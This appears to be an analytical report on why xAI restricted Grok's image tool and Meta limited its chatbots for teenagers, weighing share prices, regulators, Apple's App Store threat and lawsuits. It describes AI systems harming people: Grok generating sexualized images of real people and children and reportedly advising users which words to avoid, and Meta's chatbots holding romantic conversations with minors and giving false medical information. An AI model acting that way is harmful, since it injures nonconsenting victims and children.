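Investors paid $75 billion for SpaceX shares. Some objected to the terms, but mostly for reasons other than the chatbots. The Council of Institutional Investors had complained about voting rights. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter of 16 June that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. SOC also asked whether the company should have tested xAI's assets for impairment,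 which means checking whether they were worth less than the value recorded in the accounts.

### What a share price can show

SpaceX's shares reached $211 within days of the sale, according to Nusca (2026). On 4 August they closed at $125.33, below the original $135, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and they fell again after the company released its first quarterly results that evening. By October they had recovered to about $146, based on the estimate in Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) that one share for each of the 72 million children in the United States would be worth about $10.5 billion.

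None of these share price movements measures what the Grok scandals cost. Investors had known about the images for five months when they first bought the shares, so the price already reflected any damage they expected. After that, only news could move the price, and the news in August was mostly financial. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that analysts raised their forecasts of SpaceX's profits after the results, but also sharply raised their estimates of its spending on equipment.

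The high price doesn't prove that the scandals did no financial damage, either, because xAI might have been worth more without them. The company was private in July 2025 and January 2026, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted on the day.

Meta's shares rose very slightly on 14 August 2025, after Reuters published its article early that day, and again the next day, when Senator Hawley announced an investigation. They fell by about 6% over the following four trading days. The share price could therefore be used to argue either that investors ignored the scandal or that they punished Meta, depending on whether one looks at the first two days or all six.

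The first two days are better evidence than the later fall, because investors can read a Reuters article within minutes. During the later fall, technology shares were declining generally, and Meta was in the news for reorganizing its AI division and freezing recruitment. Armour and colleagues excluded cases with overlapping news like this. But the first two days cannot prove that the scandal had no effect on Meta's share price, since a single company's shares move enough for ordinary reasons to hide a loss.

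Suppose Meta's daily share returns typically differ by 1.5% from what the wider market's movements would predict. Over three days, these random differences would have a standard deviation of 1.5% × √3, or about 2.6%. British firms that wronged their customers or investors lost roughly that share of their value on average. Meta was worth almost $2 trillion at the time, so a similar loss would have been about $50 billion, and it could have gone unnoticed because it was no larger than ordinary noise. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging many cases, which is impossible with one scandal at one company.

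Still, a very large loss would have been easy to see. On 30 October 2025 Meta's shares fell 11% in a day, after the company told investors that its spending on AI would rise steeply. They had no comparable fall after the chatbot revelations. The share price therefore gave executives much more reason to worry about the cost of data centres than about chatbots that flirted with children.

### Anthropic rents the data centres

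Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, four months after the peak of the image scandal. Of xAI's potential business partners, Anthropic was perhaps the most likely to avoid the company for reputational reasons, because it presents itself as especially careful about safety and one of its researchers had called the launch of Grok 4 "reckless". Google made a similar agreement with SpaceX in June, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*.

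SpaceX's new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of its AI business's $2.56 billion in second-quarter revenue and carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, SiliconANGLE reports. One buyer, which SpaceX calls only "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. Customer B is apparently Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers. If so, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $1.5 billion that quarter, roughly four times as much as all of X's advertisers together.

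In the third quarter the AI business overtook Starlink, with revenue of $7.56 billion to Starlink's $5.25 billion. Gerut attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of the maker of the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX earned a net profit of $4.4 billion, after a loss of $541 million the quarter before.

Anthropic could rent a data centre from SpaceX without endorsing Grok. AI companies were very short of computing capacity, SpaceX had some to spare, and few of Claude's users would know or care who owned the data centre it ran in. Morningstar argues that the deal shows that the data centres are valuable whether or not anyone wants Grok. But the money still goes to Grok's owner, and Anthropic, though cautious about its own products, bought from a company whose conduct its staff had criticized.

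Anthropic provides a fifth of the revenue, so the deal could in principle let it insist on better safeguards for Grok, and it would have more reason than most customers to do so. But Anthropic also needs the computers, and its contract may not allow it to leave over a scandal in another product. The rent also makes SpaceX less dependent on Grok's own customers and on X's advertisers, so it has less to lose by offending them.

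### The people who left

Employees can leave too, and many at xAI did. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who had explained the February 2025 change to Grok's instructions, left that August to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. He left on friendly terms and did not cite the Hitler posts as a reason. In December, three senior safety staff announced that they were leaving. Most of the remaining co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to SOC's letter. In March, Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

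Such departures can hurt an AI company more than losing a few advertisers, because few people can lead the training of a large model. It is much less clear that the scandals caused the departures. Some former staff complained about safety and the emphasis on sexual content. But the co-founders left just after the merger, which turned their holdings into shares of a company about to go public and gave them less reason to stay. Musk was also reorganizing xAI and was dissatisfied with its progress, so some may have left because he wanted them to.

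A rich owner can also replace people who leave by buying another company. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The deal brought a new group of AI engineers as well as the product. Few start-ups could have recovered this way after losing most of their founders.

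## What made xAI restrict Grok?

xAI restricted Grok's ability to undress people in images twice within a week in January 2026, though users, advertisers and investors had given it little reason to. Government threats fit the timing and form of the restrictions better than any loss of customers does. For the separate Grok app, Apple's threat to remove it from the App Store may have mattered just as much. Public anger seems to have influenced xAI mainly by prompting these threats.

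### Two restrictions in January

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records what officials around the world did in the first half of January. The table lists the main events alongside xAI's restrictions.

| January 2026 | Official pressure | New restriction on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate | None |
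| 3 | India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice and demands a report on what it is doing | None |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation; the European Commission calls the images illegal | None |
| 8 | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year; Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, backs Ofcom to act | None |
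| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for X to explain itself; three US senators write to Apple and Google | Only paying accounts can make images on X |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does | None |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X, which could end in a fine or a ban | None |
| 13 | Malaysia announces legal action against X and xAI | None |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Blocks on revealing images of real people |

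On 9 January, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Nolan, 2026). X holds subscribers' names and card details, so it could identify anyone who made an illegal image. But TechSpot pointed out that people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app, which does not publish them. The change therefore did more to clear the images from public view than to stop people from making them.

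It had some effect. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described noticeably fewer explicit images that day. European authorities were not satisfied, according to the Associated Press's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

Ofcom's deadline, the Commission's order and Starmer's threat were the pressures that preceded the limit to paying users. The limit came a day before the first of the Indonesian and Malaysian bans, though *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes it as a response to events that included both bans.

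X's safety team announced a second, stricter set of restrictions on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and making any image through that account would remain a paid feature. X also said it would "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, stopping all users from generating them where they are illegal (The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026)).

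Andrews notes that X made these changes shortly after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation. But X can hardly have designed and built them in a few hours, so the investigation could have affected only when X announced them. AI Forensics also found that images of people in minimal clothing were already much rarer on X by 13 and 14 January, which suggests that something had changed earlier. Either non-paying users had made most of the sexual requests, or xAI had tightened its filters before saying so.

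### Apple's private threat

xAI was also negotiating with Apple, though the public did not know it at the time. The three senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had asked Apple and Google to enforce their own rules against X and Grok. Apple described what it had done in a reply of 30 January, which NBC News later obtained.

According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules against offensive content and demanded a plan for moderating them. xAI submitted an update, but Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough". When xAI tried again, Apple accepted that X had mostly solved its problems but rejected Grok a second time, warning that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok.

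The Next Web says these exchanges explain why xAI's January announcements seemed so inconsistent. That is plausible, since a company would announce several fixes if Apple kept rejecting them. But The Next Web doesn't date the rejections, so it is unclear whether they came before or after the restrictions of 9 and 14 January. They most likely concerned the separate app, because Apple kept demanding changes to it after accepting X.

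Apple does business with xAI but has no legal authority over it, so its threat counts as reputational pressure in the broad sense. The pressure was unusually strong because Apple could have cut Grok off from new iPhone users who had no objection to it, whereas an advertiser that leaves X takes away only its own money. Apple also had its own reputation to consider, since senators and advocacy groups were publicly asking why it still offered the apps.

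### Did the restrictions work?

xAI's restrictions reduced the number of sexualized images but did not stop them. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, accepting that its measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images", in the words of the North Carolina Department of Justice. They asked how xAI would prevent Grok from producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures.

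Testers kept finding gaps:

- In January, TechSpot cited reports that users could easily get around the new block on editing.
- In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people after the tester had warned it that they did not consent.
- In April, NBC News found that Grok was still producing sexualized images in public, some of them of actors and pop stars.
- In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available on Grok's platform, although hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones.
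- Investigators for Virginia's attorney general found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users which words to avoid, according to the state's lawsuit.

Such tests show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. Fontana and colleagues found a rate of about 3% in public conversations from February and March, which is a better guide to frequency. That rate is far lower than in early January, but it still means a great many images for a service of Grok's size.

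X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Silverman reports that nearly 30% of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still public a week or more later.

### Which pressure fits best?

The dates alone are weak evidence that government pressure led xAI to restrict Grok. The dated entries in Hendrix and Jahangir's record include an official action or statement on, or the day before, 12 of the 13 days from 2 to 14 January. Even randomly chosen dates would therefore very probably have looked like responses to a government.

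The form of the restrictions is better evidence. X applied the geoblock only where the images were illegal, although they harm women just as much in other countries and may be equally disgusting to people there. X would have had good reason to make the rule depend on local law if it feared being shut out of particular countries, but little reason if it mainly feared disgust. Local law does not explain everything, though, because the block on editing through X's Grok account applied everywhere.

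Musk's past conduct also suggests that he responds more to governments than to commercial pressure. When large advertisers left X in 2023, he insulted them. When Brazil blocked X in 2024 for defying a judge's order, the company gave in and Brazil lifted the ban (Reuters, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). Commercial pressure in January 2026 was weak by comparison, since Grok's downloads were rising and Musk was boasting about them.

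Hiding the images from X's public feed while leaving the separate app open is what a company would do if it were worried about its image, or if regulators were asking about X, as Ofcom was. This choice therefore does not help to show which motive led xAI to restrict Grok.

Ofcom's deadline and the threats around it most likely led to the first restriction, and the blocks in Asia and Ofcom's formal investigation most likely led to the second. Apple probably forced some of the later changes to the app. The letter from the 35 attorneys general and the investigation that Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened in February came too late to have caused either restriction on X. These are inferences from dates and behaviour, because X did not credit any of these pressures in its announcements.

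### What the law can do that reputation can't

Reputation restrains a firm only if the people who deal with it care enough to stop doing so, but a government can block a product or fine its maker even if every customer is happy. Armour and colleagues found that share prices hardly react when a firm harms outsiders, so government action matters most in cases like Grok's, where most of the victims were outsiders.

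The formula from the first section can include the law. Let L be the loss that authorities could impose after a scandal and k the chance that they would impose it. The firm then holds the feature back if

p × w × (D + sV + kL) > G

In the last row of the first section's table, the firm released the chatbot because the expected loss of $0.12 billion was less than the gain of $0.2 billion. Suppose that a scandal also brings a 25% chance of a $2 billion penalty. The possible damage then rises from $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, and the expected loss rises to $0.22 billion. This is more than the gain, so the firm does not release the chatbot, even though its customers care no more than before.

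The effect of a fine still depends on w, the weight the decision-maker gives to losses, so a sufficiently rich and stubborn owner can ignore it. A national block is harder to ignore because it takes users away whether or not the owner minds losing them.

Legal pressure has weaknesses too, since it depends on officials who are willing to use it and a company that will obey. In April 2026 Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who wanted to question him about allegations that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. In January he had complained of censorship, and Lawfare reports that the US State Department soon warned Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". A company with powerful allies can hope that they will make a foreign regulator back down, but X still announced its January restrictions.

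Investigations are also slow. Malaysia and Indonesia could block Grok at once, while Britain and the European Union took what Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) call more gradual steps. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission said on 8 January that its order to keep documents was not a new formal investigation. It did investigate later, but in December Vergnolle (2026) still treated the case as a test of whether the Commission could enforce the Digital Services Act, its main law on large online platforms. So the threat of a penalty seems to have changed Grok within days, long before these investigations could lead to one.

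Publicity helped to set off the legal pressure. Reuters described the flood of images on 3 January, and Ofcom and the Commission responded publicly two days later. Publicity alerts officials to a harm, and elected officials have more reason to act when voters are angry. Bad publicity can therefore restrain a firm that has lost hardly any customers. New rules were also coming. The Take It Down Act, an American law requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request, became enforceable in May 2026, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

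### The first lawsuits

Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, sued xAI in federal court in California on 16 March 2026. Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes thirteen claims on behalf of them and other victims. The claims include producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material, selling a defectively designed product, negligence and public nuisance.

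In their complaint, the plaintiffs argue that xAI made the images, because the user only types a request and the model carries out every step of generating a new picture. If a court agrees, xAI would find it much harder to present itself as a platform that others misused. The plaintiffs also allege that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, many of them abroad, whose customers used it to make abuse material. If that is true, a filter on X or in the Grok app might not stop people from making such material through those companies' apps.

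Baltimore sued eight days later. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the city's consumer protection ordinance and says that X and xAI promised rules against sexual images of real people while Grok was breaking them. The city wants civil penalties, refunds for consumers, the surrender of profits and a court order against further deception. The complaint also criticizes the January limit to paying users for "leaving the underlying risks intact".

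By November, more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals were pending, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation* (2026). One plaintiff is Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament. In her case, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. The company is also suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

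SpaceX set aside $530 million for litigation of all kinds, so the sum does not show how much the company expected Grok's images to cost. SpaceX's AI business alone took in that much revenue in about a week in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors may have worried more about the warning in SpaceX's prospectus that inquiries into its products could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Reuters could not tell whether this meant that a country might shut out only xAI or all of SpaceX. If a government barred Starlink because of Grok, Grok's legal problems would hurt another SpaceX business, which customers' reactions to Grok did not do.

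### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Their attorneys general, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, filed separate but coordinated cases against SpaceX, X and xAI in their own state courts. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering a lawsuit. The claims below about the company's conduct are the states' allegations.

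Both cases rest on consumer protection law. Virginia says the companies misled the public by claiming to have safeguards that they did not have or did not enforce. Oregon adds that they failed to disclose known risks and that some of their practices were "unconscionable". This approach helps the states because they mainly have to prove the companies' own deception, and do not have to show that xAI committed each crime a user committed with Grok.

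The states point to X's stated policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and to the January announcements, after which people could still make such images in the separate app and on its website. Virginia also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. Oregon says Grok lacked adequate versions of protections it considers standard in the industry, including pre-release tests by people trying to break the safeguards, filters on requests and finished images, and outside evaluation.

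Virginia claims that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to win tens of millions of users for a lagging product, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January had used almost the same phrase, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General.

Some of the evidence for this is thin. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia treats Grok's advertised "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew what the tool could be used for, but xAI wrote that slogan in 2023, when Grok could not make images. The instructions about "teenage" and "girl" are much more damaging, because somebody at xAI must have thought about requests that mention young people and decided to make Grok less suspicious of those requests.

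Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. These rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both, so it is consistent with the state's account but doesn't prove it. The poor quality of the reports is more revealing, since fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 that xAI had submitted since the beginning of 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

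The states want financial penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders against further violations. Virginia asks for $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted ten misleading statements once each, the penalty would be $25,000. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that millions of Virginians have accounts on X. If a court counted one violation for each of a million account holders, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum if it required safeguards that outsiders could check.

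The company replied on X the same day without directly addressing the lawsuits. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said explicit images of real people made without consent had no place on X or in Grok, and blamed users. It also said it screens every request before Grok generates an image and checks every image afterwards, and that it had "acted promptly" when people misused the tool.

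Screening every request is compatible with the investigators' findings, because a filter can check everything and still miss a lot. "Promptly" is harder to accept. An employee promised on 1 January to look into tighter guardrails, but the company then took eight days to limit the tool to paying users and thirteen to block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Harrison Dupré observes that the tone was far more serious than Musk's had been in January.

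Both attorneys general are Democrats, and Musk opposes their party, so he can portray the suits as partisan. But in January Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who sponsored the Take It Down Act, also criticized the images, calling them a clear violation of that law. Jones told Reuters that states were acting because the federal government had not.

Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations. They also use CCDH's estimate of the number of images. Those reports did not drive many users away from Grok, but ten months later they were being used as evidence in court.

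## What made Meta restrict its chatbots for teenagers?

Meta tightened its chatbots' limits for teenagers four times between August 2025 and January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but no government had blocked Meta's apps over its chatbots, and Meta's users and advertisers had barely reacted. The first change followed a reporter's questions. The others came amid bad publicity, official inquiries and an approaching trial, so it is harder to tell what prompted them.

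### The deleted passages

Meta kept the passages about romance with children through the spring of 2025, when senators and 28 state attorneys general complained about its chatbots, and removed them only after Horwitz asked about them in early August. The attorneys general objected that Meta did not even warn parents that its chatbot could expose children to sexually explicit content, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025).

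Those officials were relying on press reports about how the chatbots behaved, and Meta could dismiss the tests behind those reports as contrived. Horwitz had Meta's own written rules, so the company could not dispute what they allowed. It also knew an article was coming.

The formula from the first section shows why this made such a difference. In that example, a scandal would cost the firm $1.5 billion, and the risky feature would gain it $0.2 billion. If the chance of scandal is 20%, a decision-maker who gives the loss half its proper weight sees an expected loss of only $0.15 billion and goes ahead. Once a reporter has the evidence, the chance is close to 100%, and the same person sees a loss of $0.75 billion. Even someone who gave the loss only 14% of its proper weight would hold back.

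Of everything xAI and Meta did, this is the clearest sign that concern for reputation restrained either company, because Meta acted before any customer could have left over the passages and before officials had read about them. Meta may have had other motives, such as fear of lawsuits. Some senior people may also have first heard of the passages through Horwitz's questions and been sincerely appalled, though that would still mean Meta's leaders read their own rules only because a journalist asked about them.

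However, the threat of reputational damage restrained Meta only very late. Deleting the passages could not prevent the scandal, and only allowed Meta to say that they were gone by the time the public heard of them. Removing a few examples from a document also takes much less work than retraining a chatbot. A company that reacts only when exposure is certain will not fix problems that journalists have not found.

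### New limits on conversations with teenagers

On 29 August, two weeks after Reuters published its article, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct teenagers to expert help. The chatbots would also avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. Meta limited teenagers to a selection of AI characters meant for education and creativity. It called these measures interim and promised more lasting ones.

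The Reuters article can explain the limit on romance, but it was not about suicide or eating disorders. Common Sense Media had tested Meta AI on those topics, among other subjects, and published its tests the day before Meta's announcement. Meta may have been working on the changes for longer, but the match in subject and date suggests that the tests influenced at least the announcement. The chatbot's answers took longer to improve, and the group's researchers were still getting similar ones two weeks later.

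### A film rating and controls for parents

In mid-October Meta said its AI would follow the standard of PG-13 films when talking to teenagers. PG-13 is the American rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Parents understand it far more easily than a 200-page internal document. But a film rating is an odd standard for a chatbot, which can make romantic advances to the user rather than only show romance between characters.

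A few days later Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of conversation. The company planned to introduce these controls early in 2026, starting with Instagram in four English-speaking countries. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant.

If the internal messages in New Mexico's case are accurate, Meta was now offering part of what its employees had requested more than a year and a half before. An off switch had been possible before 2025, but Meta now had to explain to angry parents and officials why there wasn't one.

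### The suspension in January 2026

On 23 January 2026, Meta went further and announced that in the coming weeks it would stop teenagers worldwide from using AI characters in any of its apps until a new version was ready. The suspension also applied to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Meta said the new version would have parental controls.

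New Mexico's case was due to go to trial in early February. On 26 January, three days after Meta's announcement, the internal messages about Zuckerberg and the chatbots became public. As a party to the case, Meta presumably knew what evidence the state had, so this may be a second example of the company acting just before damaging documents came out. Meta would also have found it awkward to defend its record on child safety before a jury while still offering AI characters to 13-year-olds.

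This evidence is circumstantial. Meta had been working on changes to the characters since at least October. While rebuilding the product for teenagers, it may have found it simpler to withdraw the old version than to add controls to it.

Meta also had less competitive reason to keep its chatbots open to teenagers. Zuckerberg reportedly feared losing the next kind of social network to a rival, but Character Technologies, a main competitor founded by two former Google researchers, had ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, after families sued it.

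### What Meta left open

Teenagers could still use Meta AI, with the new limits on its answers. This was a large exception, because Meta AI, rather than the characters, produced much of the worst behaviour in tests by the Wall Street Journal and Common Sense Media.

None of the four changes stopped adults from having romantic role-play with Meta's chatbots, or stopped the chatbots from giving adults false medical information. The changes would not have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, since he was 76.

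Each limit also works only if Meta knows that a user is a teenager, and some teenagers lie about their age. Because the changes were company policy, Meta can reverse them. It described the January suspension of the characters as temporary and gave no date for their return.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Hawley announced an investigation on 15 August 2025, the day after the Reuters article. He demanded the drafts and final versions of the Content Risk Standards and asked who was responsible for them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, summed up the reaction in Congress with the newsletter title *Chatbots Put Hill on High Alert, Competition EO Repealed*.

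In a letter of 8 September, Senator Markey (2025) urged Zuckerberg to keep everyone under 18 away from Meta's chatbots until the company could show that they were safe, a request he had first made in 2023. He also complained that Meta had ignored his earlier question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young people. He concluded that the company was either hiding such research or not doing any.

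In response to another of Markey's questions, Meta had confirmed in 2023 that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI. Markey found this especially troubling because Zuckerberg had since suggested that people without a therapist would have an AI, and a real therapist would not use what a teenager confided to improve a commercial product.

The suspension in January gave Markey part of what he had requested, since it covered the characters but not Meta AI. Neither he nor Hawley could force Meta to make the change. A congressional committee can demand documents and embarrass executives at a hearing, but it cannot make a company change its product unless Congress passes a law. In late October, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

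On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Meta, xAI and several other companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children, how they approved characters, and how they made money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But companies have to answer truthfully, and their answers can lead the agency to open a case.

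### The states

Texas was among the first to act. On 18 August its attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating chatbots, and Character.AI, run by Character Technologies. The inquiry concerned marketing rather than romance. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) says the services may have misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools.

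A week later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, citing the revelations about Meta's rules. They warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would be held accountable. Meta announced its interim limits four days after the letter. Attorneys general can sue, so their warning carried more weight than a senator's, and it may have contributed to the limit on romantic conversations. The letter is a weaker explanation for the limits on conversations about suicide and eating disorders, which closely match Common Sense Media's findings.

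New state laws were less demanding than Meta's own changes. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

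Neither law required Meta to withdraw its AI characters from teenagers, so compliance alone does not explain the January suspension. Meta may have hoped to make stricter laws seem unnecessary or to look better in court, in which case legal pressure still influenced the decision. The two state laws' rules on telling people they are talking to a machine also protect adults, whom Meta's changes for teenagers did not cover.

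### New Mexico's verdict and order

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, more than a year and a half before the public learned of the Content Risk Standards. The state alleged that Meta had created a "breeding ground" for child predators and misled users about safety on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). The main claims listed by the New Mexico Department of Justice concern false assurances of safety and algorithms that steered children towards harm. Internal messages about chatbots became public during the case but were not its original basis.

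The case had two phases (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). A jury first decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, and on 24 March 2026 it ordered the company to pay $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community that a court can order the responsible party to fix.

For that second phase, the state requested $3.7 billion and major changes to Meta's apps. One request was a ban on chatbots having romantic or sexualized conversations with minors, according to The Guardian's *New Mexico Proposes $3.7bn Fine for Meta and Sweeping Changes* (2026). On 6 August, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, about 15% of what the state wanted. He likened the psychological harm to children from Facebook and Instagram to pollution from factories.

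The New Mexico judge's order included restrictions on AI chatbots among many other measures. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) also lists a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and hidden "like" counts. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) also reports tighter controls on adults who contact minors and better reviews of reports of child sexual abuse. The measures are to last five years under the court's supervision.

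The order has little effect on the chatbots for now. It covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the measures, and Meta said it would appeal. Many of the measures also depend on knowing users' ages, but according to ABC News, federal privacy law stops Meta from using age-verification tools on children under 13. This is a particular problem for the chatbots because one example in the Content Risk Standards concerned an eight-year-old.

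The verdict and the order together cost Meta $942 million. In late 2025, the company earned that much from advertising about every day and a half. Most of the $942 million relates to Facebook and Instagram, and neither the jury nor the judge set a separate amount for the chatbots.

### The settlement with the other states

The much larger settlement has even less to do with chatbots. On 24 October 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California, only weeks after it introduced its first AI characters. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), 29 states and Meta say the states accused the company of using Facebook and Instagram to "ensnare youth and teens", misleading the public about the dangers, and collecting data from children under 13 in breach of federal law. The motion does not mention chatbots. Meta disputed the claims and said it had acted lawfully.

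Four of the states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began testifying on 25 August, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, and Meta and the states announced a settlement the next day.

The agreement extends beyond the 29 states that brought that lawsuit. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and provides for payments of up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so some reports give a total of $18 billion. The agreement also settles older claims about Facebook users' data and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Weiser announces historic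 settlement with Meta*.

Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the $17.1 billion settlement only if Google and TikTok both adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks, and each pays about as much itself (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Otherwise Meta pays less than $13 billion over ten years. The judge has approved the agreement.

| Outcome in 2026 | Sum | Place of chatbots |
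|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury verdict, March | $375 million | Not among the main claims |
| New Mexico judge's order, August | $567 million | Restrictions on chatbots are one of many measures |
| Settlement with 47 states, August | Up to $17.1 billion | Absent from the states' claims and from California's list of terms |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Teenagers get two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit. Meta must also block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., hide the number of "likes" from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and pay for an independent auditor. These terms cover more than chatbots, so the $17.1 billion should not be treated as the price of Meta's chatbot rules.

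The settlement could still affect the chatbots indirectly. Meta must get better at spotting teenagers who claim to be adults, which should also make it harder for them to reach chatbots meant for adults. The two-hour limit presumably applies to talking to Meta AI on Instagram too, but it covers only Facebook and Instagram, and Meta AI also runs in WhatsApp and its own app. The settlement also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. If that covers chatbots inside Instagram, a false assurance about them could bring the company back to court.

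Both outcomes also reflect a concern about competitors. Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling because other social networks also use them and limiting only Meta would have harmed it. Meta made a similar point about the settlement when it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt a "new industry standard" (Meta (2026)). Calvert notes that Meta would lose less to its rivals if they had to make the same changes. A company that fears losing teenagers to competitors will accept a restriction more readily if they face it too, and this probably applies to companion chatbots.

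New Mexico did not join the settlement. According to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that it left out child protections New Mexico had already won at trial. Those protections seem to include the limits on chatbots. The settlement is stricter on time spent, though, since New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month allows about three hours a day.

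The attorneys general who settled with Meta still considered chatbots an open issue. Phil Weiser of Colorado said on the day of the announcement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern". In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expected the states to put more pressure on the companies that make them.

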